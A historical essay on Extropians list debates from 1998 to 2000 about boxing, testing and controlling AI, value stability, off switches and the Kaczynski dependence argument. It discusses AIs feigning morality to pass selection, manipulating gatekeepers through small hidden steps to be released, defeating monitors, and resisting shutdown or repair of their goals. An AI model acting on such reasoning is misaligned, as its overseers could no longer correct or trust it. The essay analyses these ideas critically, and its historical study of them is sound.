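Brown ended his list of six reasons by saying that some were more serious than others, but that this wasn't the point. He was "only human" and had thought of them all in fifteen minutes. He asked what something with an IQ of 1,000, or worse, 1,000,000, would think of. He meant that the AI would be much cleverer than he was. The numbers aren't really measurements, since IQ scores rank people against other people and a score of 1,000 would be sixty standard deviations above the average.

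The inference does show that nobody should treat a list of six routes as complete. Containment can fail through a single overlooked route because the AI needs only one. If a site has a 95% chance of blocking each route, independently of the others, it has about a 74% chance of blocking all six, and less than a 5% chance of blocking all of them if there are sixty.

Real escape routes are not independent, though. Cutting the network cable closes many at once, including some that nobody has thought of. Atkins also had only an hour to work on his reply, and he weakened most of Brown's list in a paragraph. The keepers of a real AI would have years, and they would design the room before the AI could study it. Brown also hadn't shown that any of his routes would work. Winning a lawsuit for the AI's freedom, for example, would take much longer than thinking of one.

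A more intelligent AI will find more ways out only if more exist. A genius can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the game is too simple to allow a move the child can't foresee. Atkins's sealed room was an attempt to limit the AI's options in the same way. It might work for a machine that only factors numbers. But a machine that advises a company on how to run its business has far more options, and Brown's inference is much more persuasive in that case.

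Another member, Ken Clements, reported a more careful version of the experiment in December 1999, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted. Clements and some others had tried to design ways of preventing a runaway AI, and had found a way around every one. They concluded that either nobody could stop it or it would take "greater minds than ours". This is better evidence than Brown's fifteen minutes because the same people worked on both the defence and the attack. It is still a report of one group's failure, and Clements allowed that others might do better.

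### Hanson's proposal to test AIs and release the moral ones

Crocker's keeper had relied on what a boxed AI told him, but Hanson suggested using confinement to test how AIs behaved. People would create many different AIs, observe how they treated each other in contained environments, and repeatedly select those whose behaviour they judged "moral". Once the AIs' good behaviour seemed stable, people could release them into the wider world.

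Yudkowsky replied that anything people could safely put in a contained environment "isn't any sort of AI that we need to worry about". He was talking about Powers and the Minds that run the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, "not your mail filter". He thought Hanson's method might protect the world's data network but would not protect humanity's survival. For a real superintelligence, he would rather have three million lines of Asimov's laws written in COBOL, an old business programming language, than run evolutionary simulations.

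"Superpowers will evolve from smaller powers", Hanson (1998) replied on 10 December in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*. So while only smaller powers are possible, he wrote, people might try to make them moral in the hope that their descendants will inherit some of that morality. He added that Yudkowsky's COBOL option had the same limitation, since people can put lines of law only into smaller powers and then hope that the larger powers they become won't want to remove those lines.

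Hanson's reply is a good one, because Yudkowsky had considered AIs only at a single moment, when each is either weak enough to contain or strong enough to matter. Hanson pointed out that a weak AI may become a strong one, which is a reason to worry about it early. He said only that people might try this and might hope for some inheritance.

The plan works only if there is a period when AIs are capable enough to test but still weak enough to contain. In *RE: Paths to Uploading*, Brown (January 1999) described the conditions under which he expected a sudden leap to superintelligence, a scenario he considered neither inevitable nor even the most likely. One condition was that the first program able to write software as well as a human would arrive only after computers had become much faster than the human mind, which he guessed would happen between 2010 and 2020. Such a program would have speed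 to spare from the start. If it arrived earlier, on slower machines, Hanson's testers would probably have longer to work with weaker AIs. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about how suddenly AIs would gain power in a long online debate in late 2008.

### Would the good behaviour last?

Time alone would not make the plan work, because a weak AI may behave well for reasons that disappear when it becomes strong. In Hanson's contained environments, AIs of similar ability could punish one another. Mortensen (1999), in *Moral behavior of SIs*, proposed a similar plan, using simulated evolution to breed AIs that play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. This strategy encourages cooperation when the other side can retaliate, but humans may be unable to retaliate against a superintelligence. It might keep cooperating out of habit, as travellers tip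 in restaurants they will never visit again, but a test among equals wouldn't show whether it would.

A released AI may also change its own program. On 15 December Clemmensen (1998) objected to a scheme that relied on AIs being unable to alter their basic goals. He expected most researchers to be tempted to let an AI program itself, and the scheme would fail if even one did. He also argued that an AI uses its intelligence to pursue its goals, so becoming more intelligent is "an obvious subgoal to just about any other goal". If he was right, a released AI would tend to become more intelligent, which is the change that would make its earlier test results least informative.

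Brown was more hopeful about consistency. On 11 December, in the same thread as Hanson's proposal, Brown argued that designers had no obvious reason to copy the human muddle of logic, emotion and impulse. An AI could have many mechanisms for suggesting goals but only one for choosing among them, and another that enforced its moral rules everywhere. Such an AI would have a "unified will" and would never knowingly violate its own ethics. Its behaviour in a test would therefore be a better guide to its future behaviour than a person's would be. Hanson, who had pointed to existing programs with conflicting goals, replied on 14 December that few things are obvious about the high-level design of AIs. A unified will would help the testers only if the AI's ethics were good, because an AI with bad ethics would be just as consistent, including in hiding them.

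Hanson's condition that behaviour seem "stably" moral suggests a long period of observation, but longer observation doesn't separate moral AIs from those that behave well in order to get out. Suppose 60 out of 100 AIs openly misbehave, 30 are moral, and 10 are pretending because they have worked out which AIs people release. The first round of selection removes the 60, and a quarter of the remaining 40 are pretenders. After ten more rounds the proportion is still a quarter, because both groups pass every time.

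The testers could try to conceal the test. In October 1999 members discussed keeping an AI in a simulated world so that it would not know there was anything outside. Brown (1999), in *RE: Preventing AI Breakout*, thought that the chance of fooling an AI would rise with the effort put into the simulation and fall with the AI's intelligence. He added that the more AIs there were, the more likely one would realise its true situation. This is a difficulty for Hanson's plan, which needs many AIs. If each of 100 AIs has an independent 1% chance of noticing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, and any that notice can pass the selection by behaving as the testers want.

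Another possibility was to read the AIs' thoughts. Brown guessed that three to five specialists with an easy readout of an AI's conscious thinking could keep up with it if it had an IQ of 100 and ran at human speed. At an IQ of 200 and ten times human speed, it would be hard to find enough people who could follow it. At an IQ of 500 and a hundred times human speed, it would baffle the best specialists in the world. He wrote that the watchers would be "all-seeing", but that this is very different from understanding what they see. These estimates partly favour Hanson, because they suggest that inspection could expose pretenders among the smaller powers he wanted to test, though it would stop working as their descendants grew more powerful.

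By 2016 Yudkowsky was arguing explicitly that a misaligned AI would hide its misalignment until it was nearly certain of winning. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) accepted this but, like Hanson, doubted that AIs would gain power very quickly. Anyone who holds both views should expect people to test AIs for a long time and some of the most dangerous ones to pass.

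## 1998 to 1999: should a superintelligence be controlled at all?

The plans for boxing and testing AIs assumed that it was acceptable for people to control a superintelligence if they could. In the same weeks of December 1998, Yudkowsky was arguing that they shouldn't try. He wanted an AI to look for correct answers about what to do, and he thought that designing one to favour human survival would be wrong even if it worked. Bostrom disagreed, and several other members joined the dispute over the next year.

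### Correct answers or human survival

Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows what objective morality requires, so people should create minds intelligent enough to find out. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, rejected the premise on 4 December. He argued that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already know some moral truths, they may also know that it is good for those now alive to survive. In that case, he argued, they should postpone the Singularity by a year if doing so would make everyone's survival far more likely.

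Yudkowsky replied that people could leave this to the superintelligences. If saving existing humans was the moral thing to do, the superintelligences would see that and act on it. If morality did not bind them, there would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

Bostrom was not at all certain that a superintelligence would have to be moral, since some very intelligent people are wicked, and a mind that can tell good from bad may not care about the difference. (He later called a similar idea the orthogonality thesis.) He concluded that designers should build in strong moral drives, based on a moral system that places great value on human survival.

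Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" on 6 December, partly because he thought it would go wrong in practice. An AI with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever while forbidding them to move their minds into computers or even to relieve their boredom. As the AI improved itself, any errors in its original values would either cancel out, so that it reached the correct answers anyway, or build up into "intelligence and insanity". He gave a 1% chance that coercing AIs could bring people to paradise where the alternative was extermination. If people also had to put lasting coercions on their own minds, the chance fell to one in 10,000.

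Someone facing certain extermination should take a 1% chance of paradise, unless failure could be worse than death. Yudkowsky thought it could be, and said he would prefer a quick death to "creating our own hells".

Yudkowsky also objected on moral grounds. Bostrom had written that, moral or not, people would want to make sure that superintelligences were kind to them. Yudkowsky answered that making sure of this would be just as wrong as torturing small children to death, and much more certainly evil. The comparison weakens his own case because it relies on people being nearly sure that torture is wrong, which is the kind of moral knowledge Bostrom had appealed to two days before.

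On 7 December Bostrom admitted that if people got the values wrong, "possibly we're fucked". He thought the risk was slim, because a superintelligence would understand what humans meant by their moral terms, and designers would only have to make it want to live by them. They could also add a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule its other laws by democratic decision.

The clause was the nearest thing to an off switch in the exchange, since it let people correct a mistake after the machine was running. Yudkowsky's bored immortals could vote to repeal the rule that was tormenting them. But someone would still have to define who counts as a human or a descendant, and a superintelligence that could talk its way past a gatekeeper could presumably also persuade voters to approve anything. Bostrom's answer would have to be that an AI that really valued the clause wouldn't want to rig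 the vote. So while a box is supposed to make up for bad motives, the clause helps only if the AI values the clause and has some of its other motives wrong.

Bostrom's best argument was that protecting humans is a form of insurance, and it works even if, as Yudkowsky held, nobody knows what is moral. Keeping a few humans who refused to upload might waste some resources, but the universe has plenty. If human life turned out to have great moral value, Bostrom argued, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did. Someone unsure whether human life has that value should therefore accept the small waste. Yudkowsky could still object that trying to protect humans might produce one of his hells, which would make the insurance riskier than Bostrom suggested.

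### Is a built-in moral code mind control?

The argument resumed in February 1999 over the wording of an FAQ about transhumanism that Bostrom was editing. The draft proposed to make tolerance and respect for human well-being core elements of a superintelligence's programming, as part of "an inviolable moral code". Yudkowsky wanted it to add that some people considered this a hideous programming mistake and that some questioned its morality. He thought Moravec might agree with him, but on 21 February Bostrom quoted Moravec's latest book, *Robot*, to show the opposite. Moravec wanted laws requiring robots to be "securely nice in the first place", and thought it a matter of life and death that robots have no vote on the laws governing them.

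Brown had argued in December that a boxed AI would be a person held as a slave. He now extended his objection from confining AIs to programming their values. Posthumans would be fully sentient, he wrote, and programming them to obey a preordained moral code was no different from doing the same to "our own children, or to each other". He called this mind control and could see no moral justification for it.

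Bostrom replied on 23 February that Brown was confusing changing an existing person's values with choosing the values of a new one. An existing person has rights, he argued, so others may change that person's values only by means such as persuasion. Parents raising a child, or designers choosing an AI's values, are choosing which of several possible persons will come to exist, and they do no wrong if that person will be happy with its values and have a life worth living. He said that responsible parents impart values all the time, and compared a posthuman without any values to a clever, egomaniac toddler with nuclear weapons.

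This is a reply to the objection that designers would be violating somebody's rights at the moment of creation. The comparison with children is weaker on permanence, since children often grow up to reject what their parents taught them. On 24 February Brown argued that anyone who creates a person must give it the ability to reason, learn and grow. He thought creators could choose its personality and intelligence, but must not make it unable to change its mind about morality. The next day he proposed a test to distinguish a "motivation system" from a "mind control system". An entity with a motivation system can examine its moral system, compare it with others and alter it, whereas a mind control system includes special software to make sure that the entity never does.

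By this test, Bostrom was not proposing mind control. He had already written that the AI should be able to think about morality and change its fundamental values, and that this would be safe because the AI would not want to change them. He conceded that "inviolable" might suggest coercion. This resolved most of his moral disagreement with Brown and left the factual question of whether an AI that could change its values would do so.

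Another member, Michael Lorrey, defended a scheme that does fail Brown's test. He cited experiments in which electrical impulses to the brain made people scratch themselves, and the subjects insisted that they had decided to move. He argued that an AI would likewise regard hard-wired directives as part of itself and would defend itself against anyone who tried to remove them. Brown granted that this was the intelligent way to set up mind control, but asked how any mechanism could stay effective as an AI rewrote itself. Lorrey answered that designers could put the AI's conscience in a "blind spot" that it could not directly manipulate. Even if that worked, the AI would fight any attempt to repair a badly written directive, and this drawback matters more for the off switch than the one Brown raised.

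Brown thought education made all such measures unnecessary. Suppose he believes a claim X and wants posthumans to believe it. He teaches the first AI every argument about X and makes sure it knows that it can be wrong. The AI will never change its mind if X is true. If X is false, it may discover this, but only through new information that would also have convinced Brown.

That is reasonable when X is a claim about the world, but it fails for "human lives matter" if a mind can understand every argument for the claim and remain indifferent. Bostrom made this point on the evening of 24 February. Brown had suggested that the FAQ should ask only for an understanding of, and respect for, human moral codes, and Bostrom replied, "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there".

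### Would a rational mind change its own values?

Bostrom's plan depended on the claim that a being with a fundamental value doesn't want to change it. The reasoning is short. Let *U* be the score that an agent now gives to each possible outcome, and let *a* be the action it will take if it keeps these values. If it adopted other values, it would take some other action, *b*. Since *a* is the best available action according to *U*,

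$$U(a) \ge U(b)$$

and the agent can't expect to gain, by its present standards, from the change. Bostrom allowed an exception that he called the "mind-scan" case, presumably one in which somebody can read the agent's mind and rewards it for having different values.

On 3 March Bostrom illustrated what he meant with an imaginary robot called RatioBot, which exists on a computer screen. It has a list that gives a number to every possible state of its world, and a module that simulates every possible sequence of its next ten moves. RatioBot carries out the sequence that leads to the state with the highest number. A slightly smarter version looks further ahead and sets itself subgoals. It can revise these subgoals freely, but they serve the numbers on the list, which are its fundamental values.

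Suppose RatioBot could also edit the list. It can reach a red square worth 10 or a blue square worth 5, and one of its possible moves would change the blue square's listed value to 20. After that edit it would go to the blue square, but it judges the edit by its current list, which values that square at 5. So it leaves the list alone and goes to the red square. This requires RatioBot to foresee what the edit would do. If the consequences came eleven moves later, the original RatioBot would miss them and might change its values by accident.

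Bostrom had said that nobody tries to abolish their survival instinct merely because evolution produced it. Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to do exactly that. He wrote on 28 February that his fundamental values had moved from "eat and sleep and survive" to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to "do what is right". He argued that people also switch fundamental values whenever they change religion.

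Bostrom gave three answers. Values can change without a rational choice, as they do at puberty. What people call their fundamental values may be more like an official policy, since few would suffer torment and death for them. And people who discover a conflict between two values may settle on a weighted combination, which shows that neither was fundamental.

Each answer is plausible, but together they make the claim hard to disprove. Bostrom had said he was almost tempted to define a fundamental value as a preference that one would not want to change. Under that definition, the claim is true of every fundamental value, but an AI might not have any. Yudkowsky saw the problem and asked whether fundamental values were just "whatever values don't change". He asserted that nothing in a mind is both unchanging and given the highest priority in choosing goals.

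RatioBot showed that such a mind is at least conceivable. Yudkowsky objected that humans don't work that way, because a human purpose is a proposition, which a person can drop if they find it is untrue. Bostrom agreed about humans. But when Yudkowsky asked whether Bostrom's fundamental values were *true*, he answered, "I don't understand that sentence." Yudkowsky saw a value as a belief about what is right, so new evidence could overturn it. Bostrom saw it as the standard an agent uses to choose, and thought evidence could change only the agent's view of how to meet that standard.

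Both descriptions fit the AI that Yudkowsky wanted. Its highest goal would be to do what is right, and it would change its more specific goals as it learned more. He expected it to keep the highest goal for a considerable time, which is roughly the stability that Bostrom predicted. Bostrom objected that "do what is right" sounded almost like "do what is the best thing to do", which gives an agent no guidance. The instruction has content if there is a moral truth that any sufficiently intelligent mind can find. Otherwise, what the AI does will depend on whatever its programmers happened to give it instead.

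Yudkowsky answered this second possibility with a kind of wager, which Bostrom summarised on 25 February. If there are no objective values, nothing anyone does matters, but if there are some, finding them may matter a great deal, so an agent should search for them. Bostrom pointed out that an agent which knows nothing about objective values can't assume that searching is good, because the search itself could have "a horribly negative utility". Yudkowsky argued that people do have some evidence, since joy is more likely to be good than pain. But then people know enough to start an AI off with a preference for joy over pain, which is little less than Bostrom was asking for.

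Each man also made a request that he thought the other had no reason to refuse. Yudkowsky asked Bostrom to leave out any safeguards against changes of goal, because they would make no difference if Bostrom was right. Bostrom asked Yudkowsky to accept respect for human rights as a starting value, because an AI with an unfettered intellect would replace it if an objective morality required something else. Yudkowsky's request is weaker, because a safeguard that is useless if Bostrom is right may still save people if he is wrong. Bostrom's starting value may likewise save people if Yudkowsky is wrong, provided that it doesn't distort the AI's later search for an objective morality. Yudkowsky did fear such distortion, though he also expected that any goals people programmed in would "be WRONG" and "eventually be replaced".

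Brown's doubts also applied to an AI that never decided to change its values. On 25 February he imagined one that starts from the rule that harming humans is wrong and extends it to sentient life, then to all living things, until it regards killing cows as murder. Since it also believes in using force to prevent murder, it is willing to blow up McDonald's. It has followed its principles throughout, as it understands them. The inequality above doesn't help here because it requires a *U* that already gives every outcome a definite score, which a rule in English doesn't do.

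Bostrom proposed giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as its creators intended. Brown asked what would happen once it improved its own goal system, and Bostrom replied, "Improve according to what standard?" Brown answered that it would use the same criteria as a person who thinks hard and finds conflicts in his own values. He said major changes might take a human-level AI thousands of years, but posthumans would live hundreds or thousands of times faster. If posthumans ended up with a morality people disliked, he added, human values would have led there naturally, and he asked whether people had any right to expect more than that.

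### Shutting them down again and again

On 28 February Bostrom answered Brown with an emphatic no for the case where competition bred selfish AIs that went on to annihilate humanity. In the same message he wrote that standard safety measures, such as confinement or close monitoring by a group of people, should be adequate for AIs of roughly human level, and that only "seriously superhuman malicious intellects" would be dangerous. Four days earlier he had suggested that a cleaning robot might shut itself down if it was about to fall down the stairs or heard a human cry of distress, which he compared to instinctive fear in people. He intended such coercions for early generations of AI, and thought designers could remove them once an AI knew precisely what it was doing.

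Yudkowsky answered within the hour that the goals would still have to last into the superhuman stage and beyond. He argued that goals the designers chose arbitrarily wouldn't last: "The AIs will keep changing on you and you'll keep shutting them down."

He meant this as a criticism, but it also describes a way of developing AI. The designers build an AI, watch it, switch it off if its goals change, and use what they have learned to try again. Whether this works depends on when the goals change. Suppose that out of 100 AIs, 70 would change while people could still stop them, 20 would change only after becoming superhuman, and 10 never would. The monitors catch the 70. Of the remaining 30, 20 will still go wrong, so the chance of disaster falls from 90% for an unmonitored AI to about 67% for one that passes. Monitoring can't catch those 20, even if they hide nothing, because their goals have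 not yet changed.

If Yudkowsky was right that an AI's goals always change, and they always changed early, no AI would ever pass. People would be safe as long as they kept using the switch, but their work would never produce an AI they could use, and somebody would eventually be tempted to let one through.

He added that people were not clever enough to understand what even a half-finished seed AI was doing. It would have a special faculty for computer code, which humans lack, so they would be like a blind man studying a painting pixel by pixel. This is a more serious problem for Bostrom's monitors, but it is hard to reconcile with the picture of repeated shutdowns, because people who can't tell what an AI is doing will often not know that its goals have changed, and will leave it running.

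Bostrom also asked whether Yudkowsky, who objected to badly programmed subhuman minds wiping out humanity, would object to superhuman minds doing the same. On 2 March Yudkowsky said he was content to let transhumans make their own judgements. He said he would actively oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, but that any entity intelligent enough to do it without risking a horrible mistake should be able to succeed despite him. Two days later Bostrom called the stability of an AI's values an open question. He felt that careful people could probably avoid mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate them.

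### Den Otter and the case for delay

A member who signed as den Otter agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind. Unlike Brown, he saw no moral objection to trying, since people already programme their children against antisocial behaviour. But he put his own survival first, and concluded that people should not build AIs that could become superintelligent. On 25 March 1999 he wrote that any Power "which isn't you" was an unacceptable threat, because humans could not predict it and would be completely at its mercy. He thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could transcend and become a Power himself.

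This made other people's uploads as threatening as AIs. Den Otter told Lorrey the same day that he trusted no one, and that even the most benevolent person might turn into a genocidal Power. His solution was for a small group to pool its money and knowledge and upload simultaneously, though he had no idea what would happen after that. By his own reasoning, each member would then face several other Powers, so the plan would give them an equal start but wouldn't make any of them safe.

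Yudkowsky replied that if only one human could ever become a Power, everyone would sabotage everyone else. He put den Otter's chance of winning at no more than one in a hundred. If a friendly AI Power was more likely than that, he argued, den Otter would do better to help build one as fast as possible.

The comparison leaves out den Otter's preferred option, which was no Singularity for the time being. Yudkowsky ruled this out because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology. He put humanity's chance of survival at 30% at most, with such a war likely before 2015 and a seed AI in about 2020. In July, Yudkowsky estimated that uploading would become possible in 2040. Den Otter calculated that he would therefore have to hold AI back for 20 years, which he thought very hard but feasible. He also thought people could hide from or fight nanotechnology, but not a superhuman AI. No nanotechnological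 war came before 2015, so Yudkowsky was wrong about at least the date of the danger that made waiting look suicidal.

By March 2000 Yudkowsky was offering a compromise, a "Sysop Mind" that would let everyone upload and upgrade but stop them from harming each other. Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop, since a simple glitch could change its goals. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky was now assuming he knew that harming others was wrong, although his doctrine left it to an unbound superintelligence to discover such things. The second objection is a good one, because a Sysop with fixed instructions to protect people looks much more like Bostrom's proposal of December 1998 than like a machine that seeks correct answers. Den Otter would accept a temporary Sysop only in desperate circumstances, for example if self-copying nanomachines were already consuming the planet.

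### What if the AI is wrong?

On 12 December 1999, in a thread called "purpose of AIs", Yudkowsky wrote that the goal was to create something so much smarter than humans that it would be a better judge than they are, and that it would end human history "before it gets ugly". Kate Riley, another member, was puzzled and asked how people would know when the AI was mistaken if they always assumed it was the best judge. She said it might decide that the human race should not exist and "pull the plug", and asked whether Yudkowsky would fight it or lay down his life because it was smarter than he was.

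Yudkowsky said that he would lay down his life, "as if it mattered". He argued that if humans had even the faintest chance of resisting an entity, it wasn't a Power. If he somehow fought the Power and won, he said, his own mind would grow over trillions of subjective years until he was intelligent enough to see that it had been right, and he would then kill himself and reinstate it.

None of this explains to Riley how anyone would recognise a mistake by a Power, which could be wrong even if nobody could resist it. The story of his later change of heart assumes that every mind reaches the same moral conclusions if it becomes intelligent enough. Bostrom had argued against this during the previous winter. In a second post, which Carol Tilley quoted, Riley called the idea circular, since only a phenomenally intelligent being could confirm that the AI was phenomenally intelligent. She said that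 if it decided to obliterate humanity, she would be justified in calling this a bad judgement and taking up arms. Tilley answered that people could test a superior intelligence by its predictions. Successful predictions would show that the AI understood the world, but not that Riley could trust its decision about whether humans should live.

The next day Yudkowsky explained how he expected to lose his imagined contest with a slightly superhuman boxed AI. He said he knew enough about the mind to notice direct attempts to rewrite his will, and could smash the computer if he felt anything odd. So the AI would have to work through hidden channels, in steps too small for him to notice, until he lost the determination to destroy it. He added that a real AI wouldn't have to do any of this, because he was its friend and would release it at once. He thought letting it out was correct, and that anyone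 rational enough to put up a fight would probably come to agree.

Yudkowsky's prediction that boxes fail and his belief that people should not use them need different evidence. The prediction is about a keeper who tries to contain the AI and fails. Yudkowsky's readiness to release the AI because he was on its side shows that he would be a poor choice of guard, but it is very weak evidence about the strength of the box, since it would be easy to choose someone else. He gave a separate reason for the prediction, that the AI would gradually manipulate its keeper, but he confused the two claims when he wrote that a rational keeper would become convinced. Becoming convinced counts as rational only if releasing the AI is in fact right; otherwise, the AI has deceived the keeper.

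Ross Finlayson, who replied about an hour later, thought monitoring should increase as an AI grew more powerful. Even if the AI persuaded people to release it, he thought they could keep it out of sensitive areas with the kind of access controls they use on one another. If it proved bad for humanity, they could stop its program, though a distributed AI would have to be stopped on every machine. These measures give people a second chance if a gatekeeper wrongly releases an AI, but the freed AI can also talk to the people who run the access controls and decide whether to shut it down.

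Den Otter had already shown that someone could expect control to fail without believing that a superintelligence would inevitably be benevolent. He was as sure as Yudkowsky that people could not control a Power, but he took this as a reason to keep one from existing. In December 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs", but he continued to predict that boxes would fail.

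## 2000: dependence on machines, limits on computing power and the missing off switch

In the debates of 1998 and 1999, list members mostly imagined people losing control of an AI because it was cleverer than they were. In March 2000, members of the Extropians list began discussing a magazine article that contained a different argument, that people could have a working off switch but depend on the machines too much to use it.

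Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had written the article for the April issue of *Wired*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) describes meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and reading part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled him most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, though the book named him only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered his actions criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning". The passage came from a manifesto that the *Washington Post* had printed in 1995, so some list members may have seen the argument before.

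### Why people might not use a working switch

Kaczynski's reasoning runs like this:

1. Machines make some decisions better than people do.
2. People hand those decisions over because they want the better results.
3. Society grows more complex, until people can no longer intelligently make the decisions that keep the system running.
4. By then, people rely on that system to live.
5. Turning the machines off would therefore "amount to suicide", so people have to accept whatever the machines decide.

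Kaczynski suggested that people might easily "drift" into dependence on machines. His argument doesn't rely on people voluntarily handing over power, or on the machines seizing it.

The five steps require much less than the passage's opening assumption that machines can do everything better than humans. Imagine a program that balances supply and demand on a country's electricity grid. It is far from superintelligent, has no goals beyond the grid and couldn't hold a conversation, but it does this one job better than the engineers did. The engineers retire, and nobody trains replacements. Meanwhile, the grid takes on thousands of small suppliers that no human team has ever had to coordinate. If somebody now switches the program off, the water pumps and hospitals lose power, even though the program has never resisted anyone.

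Suppose that switching off an AI would kill 100 people in its first year and a million people thirty years later. If the AI develops a fault that will kill 10,000 people, its owners should switch it off in the first year, but thirty years later they would do better to leave it running. An off switch protects people only against harms greater than the harm of using it, and that harm grows with every vital task they hand over to the AI.

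In Good's 1970 story, the machine had to replace its operators and have its opponents ridiculed, so a watchful government had several chances to notice. The machines Kaczynski described need not do anything suspicious. Cade had already recognized in 1966 that a state gets worse decisions if it refuses a machine's help. Kaczynski added that accepting the help may be impossible to reverse later.

The weakest step in the argument is from dependence on machines in general to dependence on the particular ones that have gone wrong. People who can't live without electricity can still shut down a dangerous power station if the others have spare capacity. A society could likewise keep several AIs of different designs, as Drexler had suggested in 1986, and switch off one while the rest kept running. That would fail if they all shared the same fault, or if competition had led their owners to cut spare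 capacity to save money.

Kaczynski also had a sudden stop in mind. A country with twenty years could train engineers again and simplify the system before turning anything off. His argument therefore applies mainly to emergencies, but an off switch is meant for emergencies.

The passage also covers the case in which humans keep control. A "tiny elite" would then run the large systems, and everyone else would live at its mercy because their work was no longer needed. The switch would still be usable, but very few people would have access to it.

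### Did anyone answer the passage?

Joy barely developed the dependence argument. He treated it as a case of unintended consequences in complex systems, like bacteria becoming resistant to overused antibiotics, and soon moved on to his main worry, that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines might copy themselves and so multiply a single mistake. His remedy was "relinquishment", limiting the development of technologies that were too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Relinquishment would not stop the drift into dependence that Kaczynski described, because a program can become indispensable without copying itself or looking dangerous.

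Most of the list's replies were about relinquishment. In a long review on 14 March, Finney complained that Joy wanted to halt economic progress without counting the poor people who would die as a result, and that he ignored the dangers of the universal monitoring a halt would require. He also thought Joy had considered how bad the disasters could be but not how likely they were. Finney admitted making the same mistake about the Y2K bug, which many people had expected to cripple the world's computers at the new year.

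On the danger from robots, Finney wrote that Joy gave "only a quote from Moravec" about machines out-competing humans, though Joy had printed the longer Kaczynski passage before it. Finney answered Moravec with the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing.

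That is a reasonable reply to the fear that people would have nothing to sell, although it doesn't guarantee that they would earn enough to eat. It also strengthens the dependence argument. Each side gains from trade because it stops making what it can buy more cheaply, so people who bought all their bread from robots would eventually forget how to bake and could not safely switch the robots off.

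Hanson called Joy's article a sermon and compared Joy to a grumpy grandpa who fears the young because they are different. Hanson saw no reason for horror if Joy's descendants "incrementally and voluntarily" chose to become more robotic. But the people in Kaczynski's story also come to depend on machines incrementally and voluntarily. They accept each machine for a good reason, but they can't reverse the accumulated result.

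Hanson added that he found it curious that people were shocked to agree with something Kaczynski wrote, since a man who does evil things need not be wrong about everything. Members went on to discuss Kaczynski rather than whether the passage was right. Dan Fabulich replied, in a passage that Finney quoted the same day, that the beliefs Kaczynski shared with Joy, unlike a belief that the sun will rise, were part of why he had acted as he did. Finney argued that Joy's programme would cause so many deaths that Kaczynski would look like "a piker". On 7 April Chris Hibbert wrote that there was no reason to bring up Kaczynski except as an icon of opposition to technology.

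Ken Clements came closest to accepting the argument. He wrote on 14 March that humanity was using up its stored resources and needed new technical substitutes, that it was "past the point of no return", and that nobody was in control of technology's advance. He disagreed with Joy about whether this mattered. He saw no reason to panic, because he expected humans to give way to something else anyway, as earlier species had.

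A few members shared some of Joy's alarm. Zero Powers noted that Kurzweil seemed to give humanity a 50% chance of avoiding extinction, and wanted more convincing before he would "vote to flip that coin". Robert Bradbury put the chance at 80 to 90%. He worried most about self-evolving AIs with no moral code, rather than about people's dependence on machines. The replies that *Wired* printed were more sympathetic than the list's. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), posted on 14 June, reports that most of the 85 replies were broadly favourable, and that many agreed with the forebodings of Joy and of the Unabomber. The post's author had expected the magazine's readers to criticise Joy harshly, "as we have done here".

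The Extropy Institute's official reply was an essay by More, which he announced to the list and the press on 18 May. More (2000), in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, said that giving up these technologies would be unethical and would not help people survive. The essay, Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), argues that six billion people will never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. If only responsible people gave them up, the most dangerous people would be left with the most powerful tools. More also thought it indefensible to let billions keep suffering and dying from diseases that the technologies might cure.

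These are strong objections to a worldwide ban, but More did not mention the Kaczynski passage. He wrote that Joy cited only Moravec on runaway superintelligence. This claim is easier to defend than Finney's version, because Kaczynski's argument doesn't require the machines to run away. That difference may also explain why the passage got so little attention, since members were used to thinking about an AI that escapes or attacks.

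More came near the subject when he explained how to avoid a conflict between people and machines. He recommended absorbing advances in computing as quickly and continuously as possible, by building them into businesses and connecting them directly to human bodies, until "They become part of us". If the machines' decisions really were people's own, people would not be depending on anything separate from themselves. But an AI that runs a company's purchasing and payroll is harder to remove than one in a laboratory, and an implant in somebody's brain is harder still. More's plan to prevent a runaway AI would therefore bring about the dependence that Kaczynski had described, and More didn't say how people could undo this integration if something went wrong.

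### Rogers's limits and Fabulich's space heater

Discussion on the list returned to control in the autumn, after Leitl wrote that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they presented a convincing danger to the world. On 29 September, Yudkowsky (2000) asked in *Eugene's nuclear threat* whether Leitl was really so sure that he knew better than the people running the facilities. By 2 October, Yudkowsky could no longer tell what Leitl wanted instead, since Leitl seemed to expect disaster from AI, nanotechnology and uploading. A thread called "Let's hear Eugene's ideas" followed.

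On 2 October James Rogers wrote that most AI developers planned to "flip the switch" and watch the universe change, which he considered grossly negligent. He wanted them to run a deployment like a military operation, with many contingency plans. If the first AI was ready before the plans were, its makers should put "hard resource constraints" on it until the plans were ready. He thought controlled growth was possible because an AI must obey the same laws of physics and mathematics as everyone else. He argued that a constrained AI would still be extraordinarily useful, and could help to pay for moving people off the planet before anyone released an unconstrained one.

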